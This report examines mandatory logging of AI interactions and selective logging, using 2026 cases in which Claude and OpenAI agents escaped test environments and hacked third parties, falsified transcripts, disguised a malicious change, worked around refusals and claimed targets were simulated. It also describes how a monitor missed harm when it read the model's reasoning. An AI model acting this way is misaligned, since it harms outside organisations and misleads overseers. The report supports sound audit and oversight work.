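# Mandatory recording of AI interactions and the risk of selective logging

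## What is the record of an AI interaction, and who writes it?

Mandatory recording of AI interactions means that a law, contract or company policy requires an AI system's operator to automatically record what users ask, what the system does and what it answers. These rules have become more common as AI systems have moved from answering questions to opening files, running programs and sending messages. Most of the rules also list types of use that the operator may leave unrecorded.

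The record matters because someone may need to examine it later. In a safety review, the company or an outsider checks recorded interactions for dangerous behaviour or misuse. Reviewers can find only what was recorded, and the people under review usually run the recording. If those people leave some interactions out, either deliberately or because nobody changed a default setting, the reviewer sees only a selection and can't easily tell how it was made.

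In this report, an interaction is one exchange with an AI system or one run of an AI agent, including all inputs, outputs and events along the way. An AI agent is a system in which a model works through a task using tools such as a file browser or a mail program. The log is the stored set of automatically written entries about what the system did. The transcript is the part of the log that contains the text and tool calls of one interaction in order. A recording duty is a rule that requires certain interactions to be logged.

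### One short run, item by item

Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarise the files in a folder and email the summary to a colleague. The model only produces text, so a program around it, called the harness, has to open the folder and send the email. The harness sends the model the employee's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns a structured request to list the files. The harness lists them, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. Each file is read in the same way, until the model requests the mail tool with a recipient and a text. The harness may require the employee's approval before it passes the message to the mail server. The model then writes a closing reply.

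Two more parties are involved, the deployer and the model provider. Under the EU AI Act, a provider develops or markets an AI system, and a deployer uses one under its own authority. Here the deployer is the employee's firm. The model provider is the company that runs the model, which is often not the company that makes the harness.

| Item | In this run | Who can write it down |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | The firm's standing text, e.g. a ban on mailing outsiders | Harness; model provider |
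| User input | The request and the folder's name | Harness; model provider |
| Model version | The model requested and the model that answered | Harness for the first; model provider for the second |
| Written reasoning | The model's working notes before each step | Model provider; harness only if the provider returns them |
| Tool calls with arguments | "Open this file"; "send this text to this address" | Harness; model provider |
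| Tool results | File contents; the mail server's receipt | Harness; file store and mail gateway, each for its part |
| Output | The summary and the closing reply | Harness; model provider; mail gateway for the email |
| Approvals | The employee's click on "send" | Harness, or the deployer's own approval system |
| Times | A time for every step | Every writer, each by its own clock |
| Identities | The employee's account, the agent's account, the recipient | Deployer's login system; mail gateway for sender and recipient |

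No party in the right-hand column sees the whole run. The model provider receives whatever the harness sends, including file contents, but relies on the harness's report that the email went out. The mail gateway handles the message but has no record of the request that led to it. The harness has the most complete view, so it usually writes the log, and the record depends heavily on it.

*Thinking Mode*, a page in the Chinese AI company DeepSeek's developer documentation, includes a sample program that shows how a log depends on what the harness returns. A user asks for tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou, the model calls a weather tool, and the harness runs a function and appends the result to the list of messages. The function is a stand-in that returns "Cloudy 7~13°C" for any city, so the model gives that forecast for Hangzhou and then for Guangzhou. A log of this run would match the exchange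 word for word and still be wrong about the weather. The tool-result line records what the harness returned, which is normally what happened, but nothing in the transcript guarantees it.

Designers choose how much of the table a log must hold. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a format for the software company JFrog in which every session log needs an identifier, the harness's name and version, and at least one event with a time. Typical events are the prompt, the reasoning, the tool call with its arguments, the tool's result and the reply. A separate signed statement links the sessions to their outcome. It must name an accountable owner, but the names of human reviewers are optional. The model is also optional in the session log, which is a little surprising, since an investigator would presumably ask for it early on. The format has separate fields for the model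 the harness requested and the model actually used, each to be filled in "if known".

Kainan and Hershman describe three ways to capture the events. The recorder can subscribe to signals that the harness emits at each step (hooks), read the harness's own transcript, or act as a proxy on the network path between the harness, the model and the tools. Each method captures only the calls that reach it. If the employee ran the same agent from a private laptop with no hooks and no proxy, the session would be missing from the log, and nothing in the log would show that.

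A firm's other computer systems can also record what an AI agent does. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) treats network, identity, endpoint and data systems as separate points at which a firm can control an agent's action. Each can also keep its own record. For example, the mail gateway can log the message an agent sent, the login system the account it used, the laptop the process it ran, and the file store the files it accessed. These systems serve as independent recorders as long as the party under audit doesn't control them.

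### The reasoning that deployers cannot log

The row on written reasoning needs more explanation because the deployer often has no choice there. Before answering, most current models write out intermediate steps, known as the chain of thought, which the blog post *what is reasoning* describes as ordinary text written into a scratchpad. This text can be the most informative part of the run for a reviewer. If the agent mailed the summary to the wrong person, it may have confused two colleagues with similar names, or one of the files may have contained a planted instruction to send everything to that address. The tool calls could look identical in both cases, but the reasoning might help a reviewer tell them apart, although a model's written reasoning may not match what drove its choice.

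The large American providers withhold the raw chain of thought. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns it for Claude models. A deployer can get a summary written by a different model or an empty field, and the empty field is the default for recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5. Asking the model to put its reasoning in the visible answer instead may trigger a refusal. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar arrangement, in which the service returns only the final output by default and provides summaries on request. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide from the GPT-5.5 generation, describes the raw text as unavailable and the summary as opt-in. According to SpaceXSI's *Reasoning*, the company offers summaries for grok-4.7, its model as of November 2026.

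Some models expose their chain of thought. DeepSeek returns it as readable text next to the answer, so a harness can log it. The same is true of gpt-oss, a family of models that OpenAI lets others download and run themselves. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to pass the raw reasoning on, and adds that the company's own hosted models won't offer this "for the time being". A firm that picks a model is therefore also deciding, probably without thinking about it, what its log can contain. Kainan and Hershman write that a modern harness records the chain of thought along with everything else, but their worked example names Claude Opus 4.8, which returns at most a summary of it on Anthropic's standard interface.

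*Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026) explains that the provider's server does send the raw reasoning to the deployer's program, but in encrypted form. The program sends it back with the next request, and the server decrypts it so that the model can pick up where it left off. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXSI all use some version of this. A deployer can store these encrypted blocks, but only the provider can read them. Storing them still seems worthwhile, since a provider willing to assist an investigation could in principle decrypt them later. But Anthropic documents decryption only as a way of continuing a conversation, not as a service to auditors, and blocks from several of its newest models work only in the account that produced them or in a linked one.

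The deployer can also log the amount of reasoning, because providers charge for it by the token, the word fragment in which models read and write, and report the count. In a sample response in OpenAI's guide, 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens, about 86%, are reasoning. In Google's sample, 297 of 468 are, or 63%. These are documentation examples, not measurements of typical use, but they give an idea of how much of a model's writing can be missing from a transcript that otherwise looks complete.

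Anthropic cites preventing misuse as a reason for withholding raw reasoning. When OpenAI first hid reasoning tokens, in September 2024, one reason it gave was competitive advantage. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took this to mean keeping rivals from training their models on the text. He was still unhappy with the decision because, as a developer, he wanted to see how a model had evaluated his prompt. The worry about rivals is a good argument against giving raw reasoning to every customer, but a much weaker one against giving it to a reviewer bound to confidentiality. The withholding also hasn't always been absolute. AWS's documentation page *Extended thinking* told customers who wanted the full reasoning of Claude 4 models to contact their account team. It is unclear whether that route exists for current models.

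### Debugging logs and records meant as evidence

Most logs began as a convenience for programmers. In DeepSeek's sample program, which is typical, a print command displays the reasoning, the answer and the tool calls at every step, and the agent would work exactly the same without it. The programmer decides which events to log, in how much detail, and when to replace old entries with new ones. Such a log is fine for finding faults, but a missing entry means very little because nobody promised to record the event.

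A record meant as evidence has to meet its readers' needs, so someone decides in advance which events must produce an entry and what each entry must contain. A missing entry then counts as a finding. Tallam takes roughly this view, describing audit as the production of evidence for auditors, regulators and incident responders rather than ordinary logging with a compliance label. Kainan and Hershman apply the idea in a design that keeps the log store and the signing key out of reach of the agent's tools, so that the agent can't rewrite its own transcript. The design also blocks the release of a software change if the evidence for it is missing, whereas a gap in a debugging log would not stop the release.

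Neither design has much of a track record. Kainan and Hershman describe components but do not report any in operation. Tallam tested the core of a policy engine and left a trial with live agents to future work. In practice, many firms will be asked to produce evidence from logs that their programmers set up for debugging.

### From recording to publishing

People who argue about AI logging often conflate five things that an operator can do separately: recording, retaining, reviewing, reporting and publishing. In the folder example, the harness records the run on Monday by writing an entry. The firm's storage retains the entry for, say, ninety days. A reviewer looking for mail to outside addresses opens it in week six. If the folder held patient data, the firm may have to report the incident to an authority. Publishing the entry would let the public read it, which hardly anyone would want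 in this case.

Doing one of these doesn't imply doing the next. A company can truthfully say it logs everything even if it deletes the logs after a week, or it can keep everything for years without anyone reading it. The EU AI Act has separate articles for the requirement that a system be able to record events and the requirement to keep the resulting logs. An objection to one step may also not apply to another. "Our customers' conversations must not become public" is an argument against publishing. It applies to recording only because recorded conversations could leak or be misused by insiders, a real risk that calls for a different remedy.

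Losses at successive steps multiply. Take an operator with 1,000 interactions that fall under a recording duty, and some invented but unremarkable percentages:

- The harness records 95% of them, which makes 950.
- When the review begins, 90% of those entries still exist, or 855.
- The reviewer's search tool reaches 80% of what is left, or 684, because the rest sits in an archive without an index.

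The reviewer can reach 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.684, or about 68%, of the interactions and misses 316 of 1,000, although no single step lost more than a fifth. Multiplying is correct only because each percentage applies to what the previous step left. The largest loss, 171 interactions, comes from the search tool, which few people would think of as part of logging. So when an operator cites a logging rate of 95%, it helps to ask what happened to the entries afterwards.

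### Four properties of a log

The 1,000 interactions in this example are the in-scope population, meaning every interaction that a recording duty covers in a given period, whether or not it was logged.

Coverage is the share of the in-scope population that the operator in fact logged. Here it is 950 out of 1,000, or 95%.

Completeness is the property that every in-scope interaction has an entry. A single unrecorded folder run is enough to destroy it.

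A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries since the system wrote them. If someone goes back on Friday and alters the recipient's address in Monday's entry, the log has lost its integrity, even though no entry is missing. Digital signatures protect integrity well but do almost nothing to protect completeness. Kainan and Hershman concede that, in their own format, a valid signature doesn't show that every session was reported, and the signed envelope doesn't prevent deletion.

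Selective logging is logging in which the chance that an interaction is recorded, kept or handed over depends on what the record would show. It can happen without bad intent. A harness that saves its transcript only at the end of a successful run will lose the runs that crashed halfway, including one that crashed just after sending a folder to the wrong person. An engineer who switches off logging before a risky test creates the same kind of gap on purpose. Both logs might contain 950 of 1,000 interactions, a coverage of 95%, and so might a log that lost 50 entries at random to a faulty disk. The missing interactions probably resemble the recorded ones only in the case of the faulty disk.

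## Which interactions does a safety review need to see?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each searched their stored logs for cases where AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. These searches are probably the best evidence so far on which interactions a safety review needs to see, because they show where the break-ins happened and how easily a reviewer could have missed them.

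### Anthropic's search of its own transcripts

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Anthropic began looking for similar cases two days later. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and found three incidents by the end of the following day. In all three, Claude was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic had told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between the company and its testing partner, Irregular, and it got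 into the real systems of three organisations.

The three incidents came from six runs, about 1 in 23,500 of those reviewed. In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The earliest incidents dated from April, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed them. Nor had the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30. Without stored transcripts, these break-ins might never have been discovered.

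The July search also missed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third-party systems in January. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly and relied on an AI agent to do the searching. The agent overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found the set in August, only when they were assembling transcripts requested by METR, an independent AI safety research organisation. The mistake was in working out which runs to search. If Anthropic had deleted its logs after six months, the transcripts of the January incident would have been gone by then.

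Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. These included non-cyber evaluations, logs of subagents (agents that another agent starts to do part of its work) and reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward. An automatic filter flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

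That result doesn't rule out milder cases, and Anthropic has since published some. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, and using link-shortening services to get around limits in its own web tool. Some involved US government websites. Anthropic considers the cases much less severe than the break-ins and says they had minimal real-world impact.

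Keeping the transcripts also allowed Anthropic to correct its interpretation of them. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, largely because Claude had written in its reasoning that the targets were simulated. By September Anthropic had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. Part of the new evidence came from resampling, in which researchers restart the model from a chosen point in the transcript, sometimes after editing what it sees, to see whether it acts differently. Mythos 5 mostly continued even when researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Resampling requires the full text up to the chosen point, so a summary or a list of tool calls would not have been enough.

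METR agreed in September to investigate the four incidents independently. Its agreement with Anthropic covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. The initial term is eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. METR does not seem to have published its findings yet. Its November 5 report on Anthropic came from a separate project (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*).

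METR's reviews at Anthropic have differed in what evidence the reviewers saw and how much of it Anthropic redacted. For the November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had extensive access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on a document that Anthropic had written. Anthropic could have vetoed that review, but it redacted nothing. Without transcripts, the reviewers could check little more than whether the company's argument was coherent.

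### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation at OpenAI examined the raw material in much more depth. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises in July and August, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their account. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a shared message board that one agent had improvised, and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there. Around 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

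OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chain of thought, which its customers can't get. It also gave them a copy of the message board, free use of a model to help with the analysis, and conversations with nine of its researchers. They couldn't query the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, but had to ask for each dataset.

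The way OpenAI chose transcripts greatly affected what the investigators could learn. For the first two visits, it supplied about 285 transcripts found by searching for signs of intrusion. Such transcripts can show how an attack worked but not what share of the agents joined it, since the agents that stayed out are mostly missing. After the investigators complained of gaps in the data, OpenAI supplied an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts for a third visit, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. METR could then report that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board before and during the attack quickly joined in. METR writes that each return visit substantially deepened its understanding and led to significant revisions.

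METR also checked how complete its dataset was. It drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this it concluded that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Most of the transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, however, so METR could see only a bit over 90% of the activity. Agents had also falsified parts of some records, and METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it checked.

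The check was possible only because there were two records of the same events. The message board was a by-product of software that the agents had misused, and nobody had set it up to monitor them. If OpenAI had kept only the transcripts, the investigators would have had no independent list of messages to check the transcripts against.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, and nearly everything METR reviewed dated from July 7 or later. The investigators were not to examine the unsanctioned message boards that agents had been using in training since May, or the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after July 13. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned fixes, or whether the attack was part of a broader pattern.

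The main criticism of these terms is that the company under investigation chose the dates, the questions and the data, and could redact non-public information from the report. METR is open about most of this. It lists what it couldn't examine and states that OpenAI made no redactions important to the conclusions beyond those noted in the report. It also admits to a conflict that outside reviewers rarely mention. The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and this influenced judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They still stand by their conclusions and call the exercise an excellent precedent.

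Both views seem partly right. The investigators got more data each time they pointed out a gap, which is not how a company trying to hide the main events would behave. But the date limits excluded the material that would show whether July was unusual. The report is a good account of about one week, but it can't support a conclusion about OpenAI's agents in general.

### Records held elsewhere and incidents found late

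Some of the evidence comes from outside the developer's own review. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had acted outside the limits of a hacking exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%). AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. AISI found the problem and made it public, and Anthropic's assessment of the transcripts followed in October. A review confined to Anthropic's own tests could have missed the case.

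An incident involving a Medicare portal happened in June and came to light in August, so a log kept for thirty days would have been deleted before anyone knew to look for it. Retention periods are often set on the assumption that someone will notice a problem soon after it happens, but in several of the 2026 cases nobody did.

### Seven classes of interaction

The incidents suggest that a review needs to cover seven classes of interaction. The last column of the table is a judgement about what is enough to record for each class. "Metadata" means facts about an interaction other than its content, such as the time, account, model version and tools used.

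| Class | What a review would miss without it | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | Behaviour of models that the public never gets | Full text |
| Evaluations and training runs | Break-outs during tests; bad habits as a model acquires them | Full text for evaluations; for training, flagged runs and a large random sample |
| Subagents | Delegated work and coordination between agents | Full text, with a link to the agent that started the run |
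| Runs at outside partners | Incidents on systems that the developer doesn't operate | Full text, with a copy on each side |
| Safeguards-off use | Harm that filters would normally stop | Full text |
| Blocked or refused requests | Failed attempts, and what the user or agent tried next | Full text in agent runs; metadata and a sample for routine refusals |
| Ordinary customer use | Misuse by customers; faults too rare to show up in tests | Metadata, a random sample, and full text where a filter raises a flag |

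When an interaction belongs to several classes, the strictest entry should apply. For example, the run in which Mythos 5 published its malicious package was an evaluation, took place in a partner's environment, and had the safeguards off.

Evaluations need full text because serious cases are so rare. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that, before the summer, the company monitored some high-risk evaluations but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. If that sample had been 10% (an invented figure), it would have had a 10% chance of including an incident confined to a single run, like the malicious package. In the AISI tests, 9 of 43 runs were bad, so a random sample of ten would include at least one of them about 93% of the time. Sampling therefore works well for frequent behaviour but badly for rare events,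 and nobody knows beforehand which kind a test will produce.

Sampling works better for training, because developers run enormous numbers of training episodes and reviewers mostly want to know whether a habit is spreading. Anthropic found that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless, dishonest or destructive and justified it by saying that the environment was simulated. A random sample of 12,000 episodes would contain three such cases on average, and at least one about 95% of the time. Finding a habit early can also change what the developer does. In February, Anthropic threw away three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after it noticed the model addressing notes to a "reviewer" on tasks where no one had mentioned a reviewer.

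A main agent's transcript normally contains the task it gave a subagent and the answer that came back, but not the steps in between. Those steps need their own transcript and a link to the parent run. In the OpenAI case, one agent on the message board handed out hundreds of assignments, and other agents passed parts of them on. METR looked at 30 agents chosen at random and found that 9 had at some point received work traceable to that coordinator. Without the links between agents, a reviewer would see 9 separate agents behaving oddly and might never find the common source.

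For runs at outside partners, having the developer and the partner each keep a copy of the transcripts guards against loss and lets each search separately. METR (2026), which runs evaluations itself, announced in August that an initial scan of its own runs had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. The scan is useful because it didn't depend on a developer's search. Anthropic now asks partners who test pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow practices under four headings: isolation, checks before testing, clear limits in the prompt, and live monitoring. None of the headings is about keeping transcripts afterwards, which looks like an oversight given how Anthropic found its own incidents.

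A large share of the trouble occurred in a small class of interactions, those in which models ran without safeguards. The Claude models in the four break-ins ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models, and so did Mythos 5 at AISI. Anthropic later ran its released cyber classifiers, programs that detect and block hacking, over the three July incidents and found that the classifiers would have stopped all three. Developers have good reasons to switch safeguards off, since they need to know what a model can do. But the log is then one of the few protections left, so exempting this kind of testing from mandatory recording would do a lot of damage.

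A safety review needs to see blocked actions, which are easy to leave out of a log because they have no effect. Anthropic also tried a classifier that refuses dangerous actions in its coding product, and estimated that it would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions in the package incident. With that classifier in place, a log of only the actions that went through would omit most of what the model tried to do. The review also needs to see what a model does after a block, which a count of refusals would not show. In a limited number of trials, Mythos 5 often tried to work around the refusal, while Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real target.

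The case for keeping full records is weakest for ordinary customer conversations, because privacy matters most there and the released safeguards are working. Anthropic believes that the behaviour in its incidents is unlikely to arise in ordinary use. This is plausible, since customers' agents aren't usually told to break into things, but a review would still need to see some ordinary use to check it.

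### Should a company log all internal use?

The strongest reason to log all internal use is that companies use their most capable models internally first and never release some of them. The Indian Express, reporting on METR's November study, describes three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October. Employees were already using the most capable of them and estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the attacking agents. One of Anthropic's three July incidents also involved an internal research model, and a review of customer use would have found nothing about any of these models.

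Exceptions for "low-risk" internal work also create a practical problem, because someone has to decide in advance which work is low-risk and can be wrong in good faith. Anthropic, for example, thought that its test machines had no internet access. If it had decided which runs to log on that basis, it would have logged none of the runs that mattered. A rule that covers everything doesn't depend on that judgment, which is especially useful because recording laws often leave gaps for testing and internal use.

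The usual objections are cost and volume, but storage is a smaller problem than it sounds. If Anthropic's 481 million transcripts averaged 100 kilobytes each, a figure made up for illustration, they would take up about 48 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard drives. Agent runs can be much longer, but a company that trains frontier models could manage even a hundred times as much data. A small firm that only uses those models might not be able to.

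The main expense is reading transcripts, not recording them. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of model time in six days on roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about $300 each. At that rate, closely studying the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's filter flagged would cost around $2.8 billion. The comparison is a little unfair, since METR's transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens and it went over them repeatedly. Still, it shows why a rule to record everything can't also require studying everything. The volume of transcripts is a good reason to read selectively but a poor reason to record selectively, because a reviewer can return to an unread transcript later, but not to one that was never recorded.

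A more serious objection is that a complete store of internal work would contain research secrets, security weaknesses and employees' half-finished ideas, making it very attractive to thieves and awkward to share with outsiders. METR itself had two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes no sensitive information was accessed. This risk justifies tight access controls and may justify shorter retention for some material. It doesn't obviously justify leaving the material unrecorded, since much of it is already in the company's code and chat systems.

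Anthropic has moved towards broad coverage. Its September account describes after-the-fact monitoring that covers "nearly all internal agentic use". An outside reviewer would want to know which uses are left out and who decided that.

### Filtering first, then reading closely

With this much material, reviewers usually work in two stages. A filter that needs little computing power checks everything and picks out candidates for a slower, more careful review. In Anthropic's wide scan, the filter searched for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the filter selected, or 1.9% of the total, but not the other 472 million.

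The scan found the four known incidents again, which is encouraging, but this is a small test. A filter that caught only half of all such incidents would still catch four out of four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴ = 0.0625). Anthropic also knew what the four looked like when it designed the scan. And a filter for internet access would miss harm an agent does without going online, such as sabotaging code inside the company.

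The rejected transcripts therefore need their own random sample. Suppose reviewers draw 3,000 of the 472 million, read them closely and find nothing wrong. By the rule of three, a standard approximation, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 3,000, or 0.1%, of the rejected transcripts are bad. That would be useful for ruling out a common fault that the filter couldn't detect. But 0.1% of 472 million is 472,000 transcripts, so the sample provides almost no evidence about a handful of rare break-ins. To test whether the filter catches those, reviewers can plant known bad cases that differ from the ones it was built around and count how many it flags.

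Even a careful reader of the transcript can miss an incident, sometimes because of the extra detail. Anthropic tested its monitoring system for internal agents using the July incidents. The system flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions and would probably have missed the incident. It used a model to read the transcript, and that model judged the actions to be allowed because Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the system flagged about 50% of the actions.

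Seeing a model's reasoning can help a monitor catch harm. In the case of the internal research model, the monitor caught the incident because the model noticed and described the harm it had caused. When the monitor saw only the tool calls and results, it flagged nothing. It is sensible to keep the reasoning and run the filter twice, once with it and once without, which is possible only if the company records both the reasoning and the tool calls and results.

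### What reviewers achieve with fuller logs

There is surprisingly little evidence on how much reviewers benefit from having more to read. In one simulation with synthetic cases, diagnosis succeeded in 0% of cases with no logs, 37% with partial logs and 79% with complete logs. Missing entries therefore prevented more than half of the diagnoses that complete logs made possible. But the cases were artificial, and real incidents may be harder to diagnose, so the figures are better evidence that fuller logs help than of how much they help.

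Complete logs are no guarantee, either. In a November 2026 study of sabotage, auditors who had full transcripts did little better than chance.

During METR's work at OpenAI, the investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they gave most of it to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to follow and sometimes wrong. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two datasets. The agents also tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. When one agent had submitted a malicious change under an innocent description, the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

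A further complication was that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model METR used for the analysis, was also behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR saw no sign that its analysis agents lied, but says that it might not have noticed if they had, and that the work would have been impossible in the time available without them. Reviewers who face logs on this scale will probably also have to rely on AI analysis despite this risk. They can reduce the risk by using a model from a different developer and by checking a random selection of its conclusions by hand, although these checks again require the original text.

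### The people around the agent

Most proposals for AI logging focus on what the agent did. There is a good argument for also recording how people delegated work to the agent, oversaw it, and repaired the damage when something went wrong. A transcript contains the instructions the agent received, but it usually doesn't show who decided to give it internet access, who saw a warning, or why they ignored it.

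In Anthropic's incidents, for example, the transcripts record that Anthropic told Claude it had no internet access and that Claude then used the internet. An investigator couldn't learn from them why Claude was told it had no access when it did. The cause was a misunderstanding between two companies, and the investigator would have to look for evidence of it in emails, contracts and configuration records, or ask the people involved.

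Oversight can also fail in ways that a log of the model's behaviour doesn't reveal. Anthropic found that its automated monitors had correctly flagged some faulty training environments, but human reviewers had dismissed the flags as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. A log of the model's behaviour would show a fault that continued for weeks, but only a log of the reviewers' decisions would show that they had overruled a correct flag. A company needs that second log to choose the right fix, which is a better monitor if the monitor missed the fault and stricter rules for dismissing flags if reviewers overruled it.

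To assess the repair, a later reviewer would want to know when the company stopped the activity, whom it told and what it changed. Anthropic has published some of this, including that it halted its cyber evaluations on July 23 and notified the affected organisations on July 27. In most companies, such details would be scattered across chat messages, if anyone had written them down.

Employees may reasonably dislike a system that records their decisions, and some would become less willing to admit doubts in writing. But the system doesn't have to record every conversation. It could log a name, a time and a one-line reason whenever someone grants an agent new access, overrides a warning or closes an incident. Those entries would cover most of what an investigator needs.

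## What do current laws and standards require to be recorded?

No AI-specific law in Europe or the United States seems to have required Anthropic and OpenAI to keep the transcripts they searched in the summer of 2026; they had kept them for their own reasons. The EU AI Act comes closest to a general recording requirement for AI, but its logging articles won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and they cover far fewer systems than people often assume. US state laws mostly require published policies and incident reports. China has for years required online services to keep six months of logs, though its legislators had ordinary networks in mind.

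### The EU AI Act, step by step

The logging articles apply only to high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, and Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses such as recruitment, education, migration control and remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance by their faces or other features). A system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an outside safety assessment. A general chatbot or coding agent normally falls under neither annex.

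Article 12, as the European Commission's *Article 12* page gives it, requires that a high-risk system "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its lifetime. The log must be able to capture events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or in which someone has changed it substantially since its original assessment;
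- helping the provider monitor the system after it goes on the market;
- helping the deployer monitor the system in use.

Only remote biometric identification has a fixed minimum list of what logs must contain. They must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. The list doesn't include the input behind a search that found no match. There is a good privacy reason for this omission, since most people who walk past a camera aren't wanted for anything. But it means that a reviewer can use the minimum log to study only false alarms, not missed matches.

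The remaining duties are easier to follow with an example. Suppose a bank ranks job applicants with software from a specialist firm, which built the software on another company's language model. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked through a similar set-up with staff of an Italian bank. The software firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer. In the amended text, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets it out, their duties run as follows:

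1. The software firm builds the logging capability into the product (Article 12).
2. Its instructions for use explain, "where relevant", how the bank can collect, store and interpret the logs (Article 13).
3. The software firm keeps the automatically generated logs that are under its control (Article 19).
4. The bank keeps the logs that are under its own control (Article 26(6)).
5. If an authority makes a reasoned request, the software firm gives it access to the logs it controls (Article 21).

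Both firms must keep logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years. An investigator who arrives in the second year can therefore count on finding a description of how the system should work, but the logs of what it did may already have been deleted.

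### The new dates

The EU originally planned to start these duties in August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for Annex I. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the dates to December 2, 2027 for Annex III and August 2, 2028 for Annex I. The reasons given in its recitals are late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities.

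The regulation also exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties take effect for them, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2, 2030, but private ones have no such deadline. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 and stays much the same could run for years without any logging duty. This gives vendors a reason to launch early and to call later changes minor.

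The Omnibus moved machinery to a part of Annex I where the logging articles don't apply directly, so any logging duty for an AI-controlled industrial robot would have to come from machinery law. For other products in Annex I, the Commission has until August 2, 2027 to specify where it will limit the Act's requirements because product law already protects people equally well. It can limit Articles 12, 13 and 19 in this way, but not the deployer's duty in Article 26.

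### What the text leaves open

Outside biometrics, Article 12 doesn't name any event that a log must contain, so the provider has a lot of room to decide what to record. In the hiring example, the software firm could log every CV, prompt and answer, or just a time, a score and an error code. It would have to show that its choice serves the three purposes. A log containing only times would probably fail, because nobody could use it to identify a dangerous situation.

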